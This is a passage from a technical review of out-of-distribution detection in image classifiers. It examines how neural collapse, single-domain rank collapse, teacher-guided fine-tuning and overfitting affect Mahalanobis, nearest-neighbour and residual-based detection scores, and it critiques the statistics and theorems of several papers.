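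Mukhoti and colleagues propose a simple test for the strict kind of collapse: fitting a density to the ID features and plotting the densities of ID and OOD inputs as two histograms. If the histograms do not overlap, no OOD input shares its features with an ID input. Overlap only suggests that some do, because different features can have the same density.

Neural collapse helps a distance detector only if the OOD features contract less than the familiar ones. In the two-class example, an OOD input at (2, 2) has squared Mahalanobis distance 5 from a class mean at the origin. If training shrinks Σ_W by a factor of 100, to diag(0.04, 0.01), and the OOD input stays at (2, 2), its squared distance rises to 100 + 400 = 500. If the input contracts in the same proportion as the familiar features, to (0.2, 0.2), its squared distance stays at 1 + 4 = 5. If the OOD features contracted faster than the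 familiar ones, the distance would fall and collapse would make detection worse.

### Evidence that collapse helps detection

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, propose a fifth property that does involve unfamiliar inputs. As training proceeds, the mean μ_OOD of the OOD features becomes perpendicular to every class mean:

⟨μ_c, μ_OOD⟩/(‖μ_c‖ ‖μ_OOD‖) → 0

They trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a vision transformer for 6,000 steps on CIFAR-10, and measured the average size of this cosine at regular intervals. It settled at low values for both networks, with either CIFAR-100 or house numbers as the OOD set. Their detector uses the score

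NECO(x) = ‖P h(x)‖/‖h(x)‖

where P projects onto the leading principal components of the ID features. Familiar features lie almost entirely in this subspace and score close to 1, while a feature perpendicular to it scores 0.

The mean of the OOD features can be perpendicular to every class mean even when no individual feature is. For example, if the three-class picture had a third axis, a third of the OOD features could lie at each class mean, raised by 0.1 along the new axis. Their mean would be (0, 0, 0.1), which is perpendicular to all three class means. Yet each feature would be only 0.1 from a class mean and have a NECO score of 0.995.

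Kim and Yoon (2026) made a more direct check in *MahaVar* by measuring the share of a feature's squared length that lies in the span of the class means. The average share was larger for ID than for OOD inputs in all 22 of the network and dataset pairs they tested whose features had at least as many dimensions as there were classes. This supports NECO's score better than the cosine of the means does.

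Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, start from the classifier's weights. NC1 and NC3 together imply that h − μ_G converges to a multiple of w_c, where c is the predicted class. Their score is

cos(w_c, h − μ_G) ‖w_c‖ + α‖h‖₁

The first term measures how closely a feature lines up with its predicted class. The second uses the feature's length, because OOD features tend to lie closer to the origin. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) also reports this tendency for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The score reached an AUROC of 0.944 against house numbers after a ResNet-18 had trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, long before full collapse. Softmax confidence reached 0.913.

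In Kim and Yoon's later comparison, Liu and Qin's score did only slightly better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, at 0.904 against 0.899 averaged over six OOD sets, and the nearest-neighbour detector beat both with 0.918. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, Liu and Qin's score had a clearer lead over softmax confidence, at 0.852 against 0.808. Liu and Qin found less pronounced clusters on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and added the length term for such cases, so the advantage doesn't simply grow with the strength of the clusters.

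Both detectors show that the geometry of collapse can be useful, but not that more collapse makes detection better, because training a network for longer also changes it in many other ways.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, come closer to testing this by comparing different degrees of collapse. They trained a VGG-17 network on 100 ImageNet classes, then measured collapse, OOD detection and transfer at various layers, using four OOD datasets. To measure transfer, they fitted a new classifier to a layer's features and tested how well it sorted the OOD images into their own classes. More collapsed layers tended to be better at detection (correlation 0.77) and worse at transfer (−0.60).

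Depth confounds the comparison. Later layers tend to be more collapsed, but they also separate the training classes better for other reasons, and the correlation can't tell these apart. Harun and colleagues also manipulate collapse directly. They add the penalty

−(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖z_n − z_i‖

to the main part of the network, where the z_n are the length-normalised features of a batch. The penalty grows without limit as two neighbours merge, so it keeps the features spread out. A further block with fixed, simplex-shaped weights then encourages collapse just before the classifier. They use the spread-out features for transfer and the full network for detection, and report good results at both.

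The trade-off makes sense if a layer's activations can still indicate that an image is unfamiliar after losing most of the information about what it depicts. Detection needs only the sign of unfamiliarity. Sorting the flagged images into new classes also requires information about what they depict, so an earlier or less collapsed layer is a better choice for that task.

### What Haas and colleagues found

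Both sides cite Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Haas and colleagues trained standard residual networks with one change, dividing every feature vector by its length. On the benchmark for DDU, the method that fits one Gaussian per class, this substantially improved OOD detection, including for the worst of several random initialisations. Detection and accuracy were comparable to the original or better after a small fraction of the training time. The normalised networks also collapsed earlier. Haas and colleagues link this to the better detection but do not consider neural collapse the only mechanism.

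Ben Ammar et al. and Harun et al. cite the 2022 paper as evidence that collapse helps detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) instead summarises it as showing that representations close to neural collapse harm detection and that normalisation partly corrects this. The 2022 paper's results support the first reading, because its normalised networks collapsed earlier and had better detection.

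The opposite reading fits the 2023 follow-up better. In it, Haas and colleagues argue that ordinary collapse discards information about individual images, partly because it pushes all features towards the same length. Normalisation during training removes this pressure. If the final layer receives only the direction of a feature, the feature's length can't affect the loss, so the gradient with respect to the feature is perpendicular to the feature itself. A perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. For example, a feature of length 10 that takes a perpendicular step of length 1 ends up with length √101 ≈ 10.05. Features that training moves a lot should therefore become long, and the measurements showed this.

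At test time they switched off the normalisation and used the length as the score. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs reached an AUROC of 0.974 against house numbers and 0.887 against CIFAR-100. The lengths became more varied during training with normalisation and less varied without it.

The two papers are consistent if normalisation makes the directions of the features collapse faster while leaving their lengths free to vary. Neither isolates the effect of collapse, because the normalised networks differed from the ordinary ones in both the directions and the lengths of their features. The procedure differs from Mahalanobis++, which normalises features only after training, and from methods that normalise the network's outputs during training. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* found that normalising outputs in this way removed nearly all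 the variance from many feature directions.

### The CenterLoss experiment

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) makes the most direct claim that collapse is harmful. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each feature towards the centre of its class. Ray then combined features from an early and a late stage of the network, normalised the result, and computed Mahalanobis distances on it. A small second network turned the distance, the similarity to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the prediction into one score. Ray trained it to separate CIFAR-10 images from 5,000 house-number images and from random noise.

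| OOD set | AUROC with CenterLoss, one seed | AUROC without, same seed | AUROC with CenterLoss, five seeds (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| House numbers | 0.9163 | 0.9372 | 0.9233 ± 0.0134 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | 0.8955 | 0.9079 | 0.8930 ± 0.0039 |
| Random noise | 0.9980 | 1.0000 | 0.9848 ± 0.0213 |
| Average | 0.9366 | 0.9483 | 0.9337 ± 0.0085 |

The main result is a drop in the average from 0.9483 to 0.9366, which is too small to support Ray's conclusion. Each figure comes from a single run. Across five seeds with CenterLoss, the average ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. If runs without CenterLoss vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0085 ≈ 0.012, about the same as the reported drop of 0.0117.

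The CIFAR-100 result is more suggestive. The run without CenterLoss scored 0.0149 above the five-seed mean with CenterLoss, nearly four times the standard deviation. Ray also did not use CIFAR-100 to train the second network. But this is only one run, and a few more seeds without CenterLoss would take little compute and would settle whether the difference holds.

House numbers account for about three-fifths of the gap in the average, but they were also used for calibration. Ray kept the 5,000 calibration images apart from the 21,032 test images and used the same calibration with and without CenterLoss, so it doesn't obviously favour either. However, the second network had learned to reject the kinds of image in two of the three test sets, so those sets are a poor guide to how the features respond to something new. Calibrating on house numbers may have mattered little. With CenterLoss, the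 AUROC against house numbers was 0.9163 when they were included in the calibration and 0.9222 when it used noise alone. Ray writes that the AUROC fell to 0.8914 with noise alone, but in the results table that figure is for CIFAR-100.

Ray offers two explanations for the harm. The first, that CenterLoss compresses the space between classes, is hard to reconcile with Ray's own measurement, in which the ratio of between-class to within-class distance rose from 2.5 to 7.5. The second, that the covariance matrix of very compact features is difficult to invert, is more plausible. Ray adds 10⁻⁵ to every variance to keep the inversion stable. In any direction where the true variance is far below that, the added constant dominates, and the detector no longer scales distances to the spread of the data. If this is the cause, the features may still contain the information, and a different score could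 recover it.

CenterLoss also mimics only NC1. It does not directly make the class means symmetric, and Ray trained for at most 40 epochs. Even a well-replicated result would therefore be evidence more about this penalty than about the collapse that develops in ordinary long training.

### Which score, which shift, which layer

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) examines which detectors suit which degree of collapse. It compares 22 scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers, using four training datasets, six OOD sets and five seeds per training method. It sorts the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in the embeddings of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

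The VGG networks had collapsed strongly. On near OOD sets, scores computed from the outputs, such as the largest output before the softmax, did best. On far sets, the best scores used the geometry of the features. CTM compares a feature with the class means, fDBD measures its distance from the decision boundaries, and NNGuide uses its similarity to the nearest training features.

The transformers had collapsed much less than the VGG networks. The mismatch between their class means and classifier weights averaged 0.85 to 1.27, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 for the VGGs. On the transformers, the best scores for mid and far sets mostly measured the part of a feature that the main principal components fail to reconstruct. A plausible reason is that weaker collapse leaves useful variation outside the directions that separate the classes.

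Architecture and pretraining also differ between the two groups, so this contrast alone can't show that collapse is responsible. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore tested whether, among models trained in the same way, those with similar collapse measurements also had similar rankings of the 22 scores. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70, and between 0.32 and 0.59 after they controlled for accuracy on familiar data.

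They then used eight measures of collapse to choose a shortlist of scores for ResNet-18 networks, without any OOD data for those networks. Compared with always using the best single score, CTM, the shortlists cut the average shortfall from the best available score by 55% on near sets, 75% on mid sets and 80% on far sets. This comparison favors the shortlists because each holds about eight scores and the evaluation counts only the best of them, which nobody could identify in advance. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the reductions were about 36%, 36% and 65%. The advantage largely disappeared on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers. These results link collapse to the choice of detector, but they don't show whether a more collapsed network detects better overall.

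A score can gain from using more of the geometry than the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon's own detector, MahaVar, also uses the variance of the distances to all classes. In the three-class picture, a fully collapsed familiar input has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3 from the class means, with variance 2. An OOD input at the origin has squared distances that are all 1, with variance 0.

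Under exact symmetry, this variance turns out to be closely related to NECO's score. If the features are centred and scaled to length 1, and the class means have length R, then

Var_c(‖h − μ_c‖²) = 4R²/(C − 1) × ‖P h‖²

where P projects onto the span of the class means. For Euclidean distances, the variance therefore measures the same thing as NECO, namely how much of a feature lies in the directions that separate the classes. Neither can detect an unfamiliar input whose features lie entirely within those directions. The point (−1, 0) in the three-class picture is directly opposite a class mean, but it has squared distances 4, 1 and 1 and the same variance of 2 as a familiar input.

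Adding the variance to Mahalanobis++ raised its average AUROC on ImageNet across three networks from 0.878 to 0.886 and lowered FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. The variance alone reached an AUROC of only 0.599, so the idealised geometry evidently holds very loosely in these models. The gain also depended on whether the symmetric arrangement could fit in the feature space, because it needs at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes. AUROC rose by 0.012 for two networks with more than 1,000 feature dimensions, and by 0.003 for a transformer with 768, which is too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

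The kind of shift matters because collapse keeps the directions that separate the training classes and weakens the others. An object from a new class may still produce an unusual mixture of the remaining directions. A change of camera or texture may appear mainly in the weakened directions, so an earlier layer is a better place to look for it. Ray's experiment fits this account. Removing the early-stage features lowered the AUROC against house numbers from 0.9163 to 0.8988 and left the AUROC against CIFAR-100 almost unchanged, at 0.8967 compared with 0.8955. This too was a single run, and the drop on house numbers is only 1.3 times the standard deviation between seeds. The effect should be much larger when all the training images come from a single domain, because representing the domain then does nothing to reduce the training loss.

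## Loss of the directions that carry a change of domain

A classifier trained only on microscope slides of colon tissue can separate its classes without representing the fact that its inputs are microscope slides, because every class shares that property. If training removes this information from the features, a photograph of a house number may have features similar to those of tissue.

This would be a case of rank collapse, in which the variance of the features concentrates in a few directions and the others carry almost nothing. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the features along the principal directions of Σ_T, the total covariance, and let p_i be the share of the total that belongs to direction i. Two common measures of how many directions are in use are

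effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

participation ratio = (Σ λ_i)²/Σ λ_i² = 1/Σ p_i²

When four directions each hold a quarter of the variance, the effective rank and the participation ratio both equal 4. If the shares are instead 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is exp(0.168) ≈ 1.18 and the participation ratio is 1/0.9412 ≈ 1.06. The effective rank is higher because it gives more weight to small shares.

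Both measures describe only how familiar inputs vary, so they don't show whether a weak direction is useful. A direction with 1% of that variance can still separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly if the unfamiliar ones lie far out along it.

Neural collapse is the extreme case when there are few classes. With C equally common classes, it leaves C − 1 directions of equal variance, so both measures equal C − 1, which is 5 for a six-class tissue dataset but 999 for ImageNet.

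### Why a single domain is different

*Beyond the Class Subspace* calls the problem domain-sensitivity collapse. It defines a training set as single-domain when all its classes share a visual context, such as one satellite sensor or one style of product photograph. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are not single-domain, because their classes come from varied settings and cues about the setting help to tell the classes apart.

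When all the training data come from one domain, cross-entropy gives the network no gradient towards keeping domain cues, while weight decay penalises the weights that compute them. Data augmentation can also lead the network to discard these cues. For example, training on images with randomly altered colours teaches it to ignore style.

In a linear example, the input is x = y·a + s, where y is the label (1 or −1), a is a fixed direction and s is noise independent of the label. The model classifies from features h = Ax, and the training objective penalises the squared size of A. Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a raises the penalty without helping classification, so the best A has no such part. If a change of domain shifts the input by δ, perpendicular to a, then Aδ = 0 and the features do not change.

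The derivation also requires the noise along a to be uncorrelated with the noise in the other directions. Otherwise the best classifier keeps some of those directions to cancel noise.

### The theorem on distance scores

The paper's main theorem concerns the nearest-neighbour detector. Let P project onto the leading principal directions, roughly C − 1 of them, and let h⊥ be the part of a feature outside them. The theorem and its proof use three conditions:

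- Familiar features have little energy outside the leading directions, so the average of ‖h⊥‖² is at most a small number τ².
- OOD features also have little energy there.
- Within the leading directions, OOD features differ from familiar ones by no more than a small amount ε.

The Wasserstein distance between the distributions of nearest-neighbour scores for familiar and OOD inputs is then at most ε + 4τ². This distance is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the scores to turn one distribution into the other.

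Differences along strong directions tend to dominate the Euclidean distance between two representations. If an input lies 2 away from its nearest stored neighbour along the strong directions and 0.3 away along a weak one, the total distance is √4.09 ≈ 2.02, compared with 2 without the shift along the weak direction.

The bound contains an error, because the term 4τ² limits the change in a squared distance, but the detector's score is the distance. Suppose familiar features lie so densely in the span of the leading directions that their nearest-neighbour distances are almost 0, and OOD features match them in those directions but lie 0.1 outside the span. The scores then differ by about 0.1, but for ε = 0 and τ = 0.1 the theorem allows a difference of only 0.04. A correct bound would grow with τ instead of τ², so the scores would still be similar when τ is small.

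A more serious problem is that similar scores don't imply poor detection. In the same example, every OOD input scores about 0.1 and every familiar input scores about 0, so AUROC is 1. Detection depends on the gap between the scores relative to their spread, as with the argument about small Lipschitz constants. In the paper's measurements on colon tissue, the root-mean-square distance of a training feature from its own class mean was √0.0067 ≈ 0.08, while the class means lay about 0.88 from the overall mean. A shift of 0.3 in a suppressed direction is small compared with the 0.88 between the class means and the overall mean, but it is nearly four times the typical distance from a feature to its class mean.

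The paper's related result about scores computed from the classifier's outputs is more convincing. The final layer's weight vectors lie almost entirely within the span of the leading directions, so a shift in the representation outside that span barely changes the outputs. Softmax confidence therefore can't be used to detect such a shift, even a large one.

### Regularisation and the Mahalanobis distance

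The Mahalanobis detector should avoid the swamping because it rescales each direction by its variance. But implementations often add a constant λ to every variance for stability, as Ray's did, and this regularisation can undo the rescaling.

A shift of 0.3 along a direction with standard deviation 0.1 contributes 0.09/0.01 = 9 to the score without regularisation, but only 0.09/1.01 ≈ 0.09 with λ = 1. With the same λ, a deviation of one standard deviation along a direction with standard deviation 2 contributes 4/5 = 0.8, about nine times as much, so ordinary variation hides the shift.

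With λ = 0.001, the shift would still contribute 0.09/0.011 ≈ 8.2, so regularisation can explain a failure only where λ is much larger than the variances in the suppressed directions. The paper claims only that distance scores on such features fail, not that every possible score must fail.

### Eight datasets

The experiments use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for 300 epochs on each of eight single-domain datasets. In each run, the experimenters held out roughly a third of the classes as unfamiliar classes from the same domain. The out-of-domain images included handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, CIFAR images and chest X-rays. The paper reverses the earlier definition of FPR95, making it the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD images.

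The last two columns refer to a repair in which a second network guides the training.

| Dataset | Training classes | Accuracy | Effective rank | Mahalanobis FPR95, out of domain | Effective rank, guided | FPR95, guided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 99.7% | 5.2 | 12.7% | 12.1 | 0.7% |
| Fashion products | 7 | 98.4% | 6.2 | 6.3% | 18.0 | 2.7% |
| Food | 67 | 52.9% | 65.3 | 52.2% | 117.1 | 35.2% |
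| Kidney tissue | 5 | 78.9% | 5.3 | 3.7% | 9.9 | 0.9% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 84.8% | 4.5 | 30.2% | 47.0 | 31.7% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 99.3% | 8.1 | 13.7% | 15.9 | 1.8% |
| Garbage | 6 | 90.0% | 79.0 | 14.5% | 64.9 | 17.9% |
| Rocks | 5 | 66.5% | 307.9 | 46.5% | 389.3 | 33.9% |

The features have 2,048 dimensions, but in the first six datasets their effective rank is only 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of training classes, which the paper calls severe collapse. For colon tissue, fashion and food, the effective ranks are 5.2, 6.2 and 65.3, close to the 5, 6 and 66 that full neural collapse would produce. The garbage and rock photographs vary much more within each class, and their features have a far higher effective rank, so the paper treats them as controls.

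Yoga shows that rank collapse can occur without neural collapse. Its features have an effective rank of 4.5, but 65% of their variance lies within classes, concentrated in a few directions.

The ranks support the claim that training on one domain can flatten the features, but they don't support a simple link between flattening and failed detection. Kidney tissue is a severe case of flattening yet has the lowest error, 3.7%, while the rock control has an error of 46.5%. Low classifier accuracy is a better warning sign here, since both the classifier and the detector did worst on food and rocks, although kidney tissue is an exception to this pattern too. The detector is also at a disadvantage on rocks because the covariance matrix can't have full rank with 1,245 training images and 2,048 dimensions.

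Low dimension does seem to predict a different failure, poor transfer to new classes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with many architectures and settings, then fitted new linear classifiers to their features for classes absent from the original training. Networks whose features for each class had a lower effective dimension did worse on the new classes, even when accuracy on the original classes was nearly the same. Chou and colleagues also compared two released sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet architectures. Where the older weights had higher dimension and higher "utility", another of their geometric measures, they also transferred better despite lower ImageNet accuracy. Their measure of dimension gives extra weight to the points that matter most for separating classes,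 so it differs from the effective rank above.

### Fine-tuning DINOv2

A comparison with DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels on a wide range of images, gives stronger evidence that single-domain training harms detection. The Mahalanobis detector on DINOv2's frozen features had an average FPR95 of 1.09% for out-of-domain images. After fine-tuning the same architecture on each dataset and refitting the detector, the average rose to 22.30%. The pretrained network evidently had a clear signal, which fine-tuning weakened for this detector.

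Fine-tuning also improved detection of held-out classes from the same domain, lowering FPR95 from 81.21% to 68.30%. The frozen features distinguish tissue slides from other images but poorly separate unfamiliar types of tissue from familiar ones. On colon slides, the frozen detector's FPR95 for new classes was 100%.

The paper attributes the loss to a fall in effective rank during fine-tuning, but it does not report rank across the epochs of this run, so the cause is less well established than the drop in detection.

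### Training with a teacher

The proposed repair, teacher-guided training, uses frozen DINOv2 as a teacher for the network in training. Let u(x) be the teacher's features for an image. The method subtracts their overall mean and projects out the directions in which the teacher's class means differ. What remains, u_dom(x), describes how images of the same class differ from one another. A small auxiliary network g tries to predict u_dom(x) from the student's features h(x), and the training loss becomes

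cross-entropy + λ_T (1 − cos(g(h(x)), u_dom(x)))

with λ_T = 1 in the main experiments. To keep the second term low, the student has to retain information that classification alone would let it discard. Developers can then remove both the teacher and g, so the finished model costs no more to run.

All the training images come from one domain, so the target, which the paper calls a domain residual, describes variation within that domain, such as differences in staining or lighting. The method works only if the directions that carry this variation also respond to images from other domains.

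For ResNet-50, the paper reports average reductions in out-of-domain FPR95 of 11.61 points for Mahalanobis, 10.78 for ViM and 12.87 for nearest neighbours. ViM adds the size of the part of a feature outside the main subspace to a score based on the classifier's outputs. Two of these figures need correction or qualification. The nearest-neighbour FPR95 fell from 34.98% to 22.71%, which is 12.27 points. The summary gives Mahalanobis averages of 25.55% and 13.94%, but the results for individual datasets average 22.5% and 15.6%, a reduction of 6.9 points.

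Detection of new classes within the domain also improved, with the Mahalanobis detector's error falling from 70.12% to 59.07%. Supervised contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of images of the same class, instead raised the detector's out-of-domain error to 32.02%.

The repair doesn't help every score. The energy score uses only the classifier's outputs, and its FPR95 on fashion products rose from 15.8% to 53.7%. Accuracy improved by 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 on food but fell by 4.1 on yoga.

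According to the paper, the reduction in error grows in proportion to the gain in effective rank, but its chart shows only five of the eight datasets. Over all eight, the correlation between the gain in rank and the reduction in Mahalanobis error is only about 0.5. On the yoga dataset, rank rose by more than 40 and error got slightly worse, while on colon tissue, rank rose by 7 and error almost vanished. On the garbage dataset, rank fell. The teacher also brings knowledge from a much broader set of images, which could improve the features even if rank has no causal effect. Training the student to predict random targets of the same dimension would help to separate these explanations.

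When the student was itself a DINOv2 model, the method reduced the Mahalanobis error only from 22.30% to 21.46%. The paper suggests that such a student already resembles its teacher and has little to learn from it. This explanation is doubtful because the teacher's own error was 1.09%, and a student that similar should have detected unfamiliar domains almost as well. Instead, g may have learned to amplify weak directions in the student's features, which would satisfy the training loss without strengthening those directions in the features themselves.

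### Weak or lost?

The theorem requires OOD features to have little energy in the suppressed directions. The paper found that this energy was higher on average for OOD than for familiar inputs in 28 of 30 runs on the severe datasets and in all 10 runs on the controls. It counts this result as a successful prediction.

The measurement does not strictly contradict the theorem, since OOD energy can exceed familiar energy while both remain small. But it undermines the conclusion that detectors should fail. Suppose the suppressed part of a feature is about 0.03 long for familiar inputs and 0.1 for OOD ones. Both lengths would contribute little to an ordinary distance between classes, but a detector that measured only this part could separate the two groups well. Average energies don't determine how well such a detector would work, because they don't show how much the groups overlap.

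On the ordinary ResNet-50 features, the energy score had an average out-of-domain FPR95 of 52.69%. ViM, which also uses the part of the feature outside the main subspace, averaged 26.43%. On kidney tissue, one of the severe cases, FPR95 was 79.2% for the energy score and 5.0% for ViM. The suppressed directions in these networks still held a usable signal that the classifier's outputs did not capture.

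The evidence therefore fits a weakened domain signal in the features better than a lost one. A direct test would train a classifier on the suppressed directions alone, using labelled examples from both domains. High accuracy on held-out OOD sets would show that the information survives and indicate roughly how much of it existing detectors miss.

### The earlier claim of complete loss

In an earlier paper, *Domain Feature Collapse*, the same group (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim that supervised training on a single domain inevitably discards all domain information. They write this as I(x_d; z) = 0, where x_d is the domain features of the input, z is the representation, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

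Their proof assumes that an input consists of independent domain features x_d and class features x_y, and that x_y alone determines the label y. It also assumes that training finds a representation that keeps all the information about the label and minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The second term is constant across representations that keep all the label information, so the minimizer is the one with the least total information. This representation identifies only the class. It contains nothing about x_d, because that information would add to the total without helping to predict the label.

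The proof holds for the stated objective, but ordinary cross-entropy training has no term that minimises I(x; z). Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice.

A representation z that has zero mutual information with x_d on the training data can still depend on x_d for the unfamiliar inputs a detector has to catch. Suppose z = x_y + max(0, x_d − 10), and x_d never exceeds 10 in the training set. Then z is independent of x_d throughout training, but an input with x_d = 1,000 still gets an extreme representation.

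To cover partial loss, the paper uses Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a label from a representation that holds little information about it. If half the images come from the training domain and half from elsewhere, and e is the error rate of the best guess, then

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

where I is the information, in bits, that the representation holds about which half an image belongs to. With I = 0.1, the error is at least about 32%.

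The inequality can show that a representation contains information, but a detector's poor performance can't show that the information is absent, because the detector may be using it badly. The paper acknowledges this and says that its experiments neither measure I(x_d; z) nor prove that it is zero.

The paper's results show that the features kept some of the information that separates domains. On fine-tuned ResNet-50 features, the Mahalanobis detector had an average out-of-domain FPR95 of 16.2% and an AUROC of 0.944 across ten datasets. Without any such information, it would have had an FPR95 of 95% and an AUROC of 0.5. Error rates of 5% on one group and 16.2% on the other average to 10.6%, and Fano's inequality then implies that the features held at least 0.5 of the possible 1 bit. The paper's most striking failure, an FPR95 of 53.0% on colon tissue, came from using softmax confidence as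 the detector. The Mahalanobis detector's error on the same network was 12.5%.

The practical remedy in this paper is simpler than teacher-guided training and appears to work better. A nearest-neighbour detector on frozen DINOv2 features first rejects images from other domains, using a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. A second detector on the fine-tuned network's features then flags unfamiliar classes. When both detectors used nearest neighbours, the average out-of-domain FPR95 fell from 25.8% to 2.5%, and the error on new classes within the domain hardly changed.

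The filter requires running a second network on every image, and it is sensitive to outliers in the training data. For example, the rock dataset includes a marble countertop, and images like that raise the threshold. With the 99% threshold, the filter only reduced the error on rocks from 61.8% to 52.5%, while a 98% threshold reduced it to 27.9%.

### Reading the weak directions

If the signal has weakened but not disappeared, a detector may be able to recover it by examining the weak directions separately. Three papers from 2026 take this approach.

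In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) split each feature into a principal part and a residual part. They compute a nearest-neighbour distance in each, subtract the mean for familiar inputs, divide by the standard deviation, and average the two results. A small residual distance can then count as much as a large principal one. On a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 for handwritten digits fell from 31.3% to 2.3%, and the average over seven OOD sets fell from 36.8% to 26.7%.

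Their theorem starts from the opposite premise to that of *Beyond the Class Subspace*. It assumes that the average familiar and OOD scores stay at least Δ apart while the spread σ of the familiar scores shrinks to zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of familiar inputs that score above a threshold halfway between the two averages, and so raise false alarms, is then at most 4σ²/Δ². With Δ = 0.3, that limit is 44% for σ = 0.1 and 0.4% for σ = 0.01. The proof does not bound missed OOD inputs, which would also require a limit on the spread of the OOD scores.

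Whether a gap survives depends on the network and the OOD data, so results vary. On ImageNet, the average FPR95 improved only from 57.1% to 54.6%. It worsened for textures (from 11.9% to 15.9%) and for ImageNet-O (from 64.9% to 74.5%), a set of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the error for handwritten digits rose from 1.6% to 5.5%. Giving the residual part more weight also amplifies its noise, which can outweigh the benefit when ordinary distances already work.

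In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on a general vision model's frozen features of familiar medical images. They score a new feature by rᵀΣ_r⁻¹r, where r is the vector of its reconstruction errors and Σ_r is the covariance of these errors on familiar data. If they used the ordinary length of r instead, the directions with the largest routine errors would dominate the score.

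The low-variance directions were more informative. When Di Salvo and colleagues compared cell images with an unrelated medical dataset, the ratio of OOD to familiar squared error was 1.64 times larger in these directions than in the high-variance ones. Across five tests, their new score had an average AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.816 when they scored the same autoencoder by the length of r. Mahalanobis++ achieved most of that gain without an autoencoder, reaching 0.853 on the original features, but unlike the new score, it needs class labels.

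Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, use the direction of the residual instead of its size. If w is the classifier's weight vector for the predicted class, they remove the part of the feature that lies along it:

h⊥ = h − (h · w/‖w‖²) w

The detector then computes the cosine between h⊥ and its average direction for that class in the training data, puts this cosine and an energy score on the same scale, and adds them. An OOD input may produce a confident prediction even when its residual points in a different direction from the class average. The combined score had the highest average AUROC of the methods tested on five combinations of network and dataset, at 0.849, compared with 0.836 for a Mahalanobis detector on length-normalised features.

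The classifier discards h⊥ only when computing the score of the predicted class, although Yang, Kim and Bahk describe h⊥ simply as the part the classifier discards. h⊥ still contains the directions that separate the other classes from one another, so it covers much more than the suppressed directions, and part of its signal may come from class structure that training preserves.

None of the three papers tests a network trained on a single domain. The CIFAR and ImageNet networks learned from varied images, and the medical study left its general vision model frozen.

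## Overfitting, and detectors whose training destroys their own signal

Overfitting is one reason a detector can get worse during training, and researchers often blame it. A network overfits when the gap between its performance on the training data and on new data from the same source widens. Detection can also decline without such a gap, either because long training changes the features while test accuracy still rises, as in neural collapse, or because the training objective's best solution is useless for detection. More training data can narrow an overfitting gap, but it can't fix such an objective.

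The claim that overfitting causes feature collapse rests on three premises: that the network overfits, that memorising examples compresses its features, and that this compression removes the detector's signal. Neural collapse and rank collapse show that the third premise often fails, and the first two are no more reliable.

### Does memorising examples compress features?

A network can fit its training data exactly without compressing its features. *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization* (De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result about infinitely wide networks. Under the usual assumptions, such a network fits every training target while the similarities it computes between inputs stay as they were at the start of training. It therefore fits the data without learning new features or compressing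 the ones it started with.

To memorise different labels for two nearly identical images, a network must preserve the small difference between them up to the layer that separates them. The last layer can still compress. The usual derivation of neural collapse treats each feature vector as a free variable, so it predicts the same compression whether the labels are correct or random. Compression does not require overfitting, since neural collapse often comes with rising test accuracy.

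Some evidence links memorising to worse detection. *Unleashing Mask* (2023) found that classifiers often detected OOD inputs better midway through training than at the end. It attributed part of the decline to memorised atypical examples, and recovered some of the loss by making the trained network forget them. De Melo Costa and colleagues review earlier work that found a similar pattern when outliers contaminate the training set. The network fits the normal examples first, so detection peaks early and then falls as the network learns the outliers. Both are plausible cases of overfitting in the strict sense, but a fall in detection doesn't show that features have compressed, because fitting an outlier may also give similar outliers a normal score.

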